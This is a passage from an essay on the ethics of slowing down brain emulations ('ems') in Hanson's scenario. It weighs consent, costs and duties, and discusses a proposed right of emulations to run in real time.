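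Slowing an em is also dangerous if the era might end. If the yearly risk of a collapse that the em wouldn't survive is 1 per cent, losing one objective year takes away about 1 per cent of the life it could otherwise expect. Slowing it permanently to milli-em speed would take away nearly all of that life, which is closer to killing it than to delaying it.

If somebody slowed down an em against its will, and returns on its savings were as high as Hanson expects, the em could later afford far more life than before. But most people want some say in when they live as well as how long, so the em would still have good reason to complain, as would a traveller who was kidnapped and released with a fortune.

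Consent would deal with some of these objections, but perhaps not for spurs. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is not always enough to protect digital minds, because an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into a huge exploited underclass. A worker who happily agreed to slow retirement for every spur it made would be an example. Shulman and Bostrom also argue that mentally mature minds that have lived only briefly might have an especially strong claim to more life, if it is unfair to die young when others live long. Slow retirement would spare a spur from death, but a spur that ran as a milli-em for two objective years would experience only about 17 more hours of life, and so would gain little of what makes survival worth having.

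### A right to run in real time

In the talk that Gizmodo reports, Sandberg also raises the question of "time-rate rights", or whether a human emulation has a right to run in real time so that it can deal properly with society outside the computer. The Gizmodo writer had earlier proposed a list of rights for conscious emulations, including a right not to be shut down against their will, and says he would like to add this one.

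Under the formula for running costs, raising a milli-em to human speed would multiply its costs by nearly 1,000 if the base speed is seven millionths of human speed, by 600 if it is 1/1,500, and by 30 if it is 1/30. In the first two cases, nearly all of the increase is for computing. A kilo-em that paid 1 per cent of its computing budget in tax could support ten minds at human speed, so supporting a few retirees for each worker would be affordable. But if every kilo-em made a spur each subjective day and all spurs had the right to run at human speed, the spurs each kilo-em made in a calendar year would cost as much to run as 365 kilo-ems.

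A more modest right would require less computing and might meet most of the need. One day a year at human speed would use a little under three times a milli-em's usual computing budget for the year. The em could spend that day seeing relatives, attending a court hearing or questioning its agents, and run slowly or pause for the rest of the year. It might also have a right to run faster whenever somebody proposed to erase it, move it or take its property, so that it had a real chance to reply.

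It is less clear who would owe this. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the creators or owners of an artificial mind may have special duties to it, as parents do to a child. That would make an employer responsible for its spurs, and a bond could cover the cost. Anyone who slowed a mind down by force would presumably owe it the cost of running at its old speed and some compensation for the friends it had lost. The duty is weakest for an em that chose to retire at a slow speed with plenty of money. If it later regretted the choice, it could pay for its own speed. If an em had simply run out of money, only its clan or the public could be expected to help, and the public would have to decide how much speed counts as a basic need.

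Real time also means something different once most of society runs a thousand times faster than humans. Sandberg assumes that an em needs human speed to take part in the wider world. In Hanson's scenario it would need kilo-em speed, which costs a thousand times as much. An ordinary human couldn't use a right to run at that speed without becoming an em. The nearest equivalent for humans would be a duty on fast minds to slow down, or send a slowed copy, whenever they make a decision that a human is entitled to contest.
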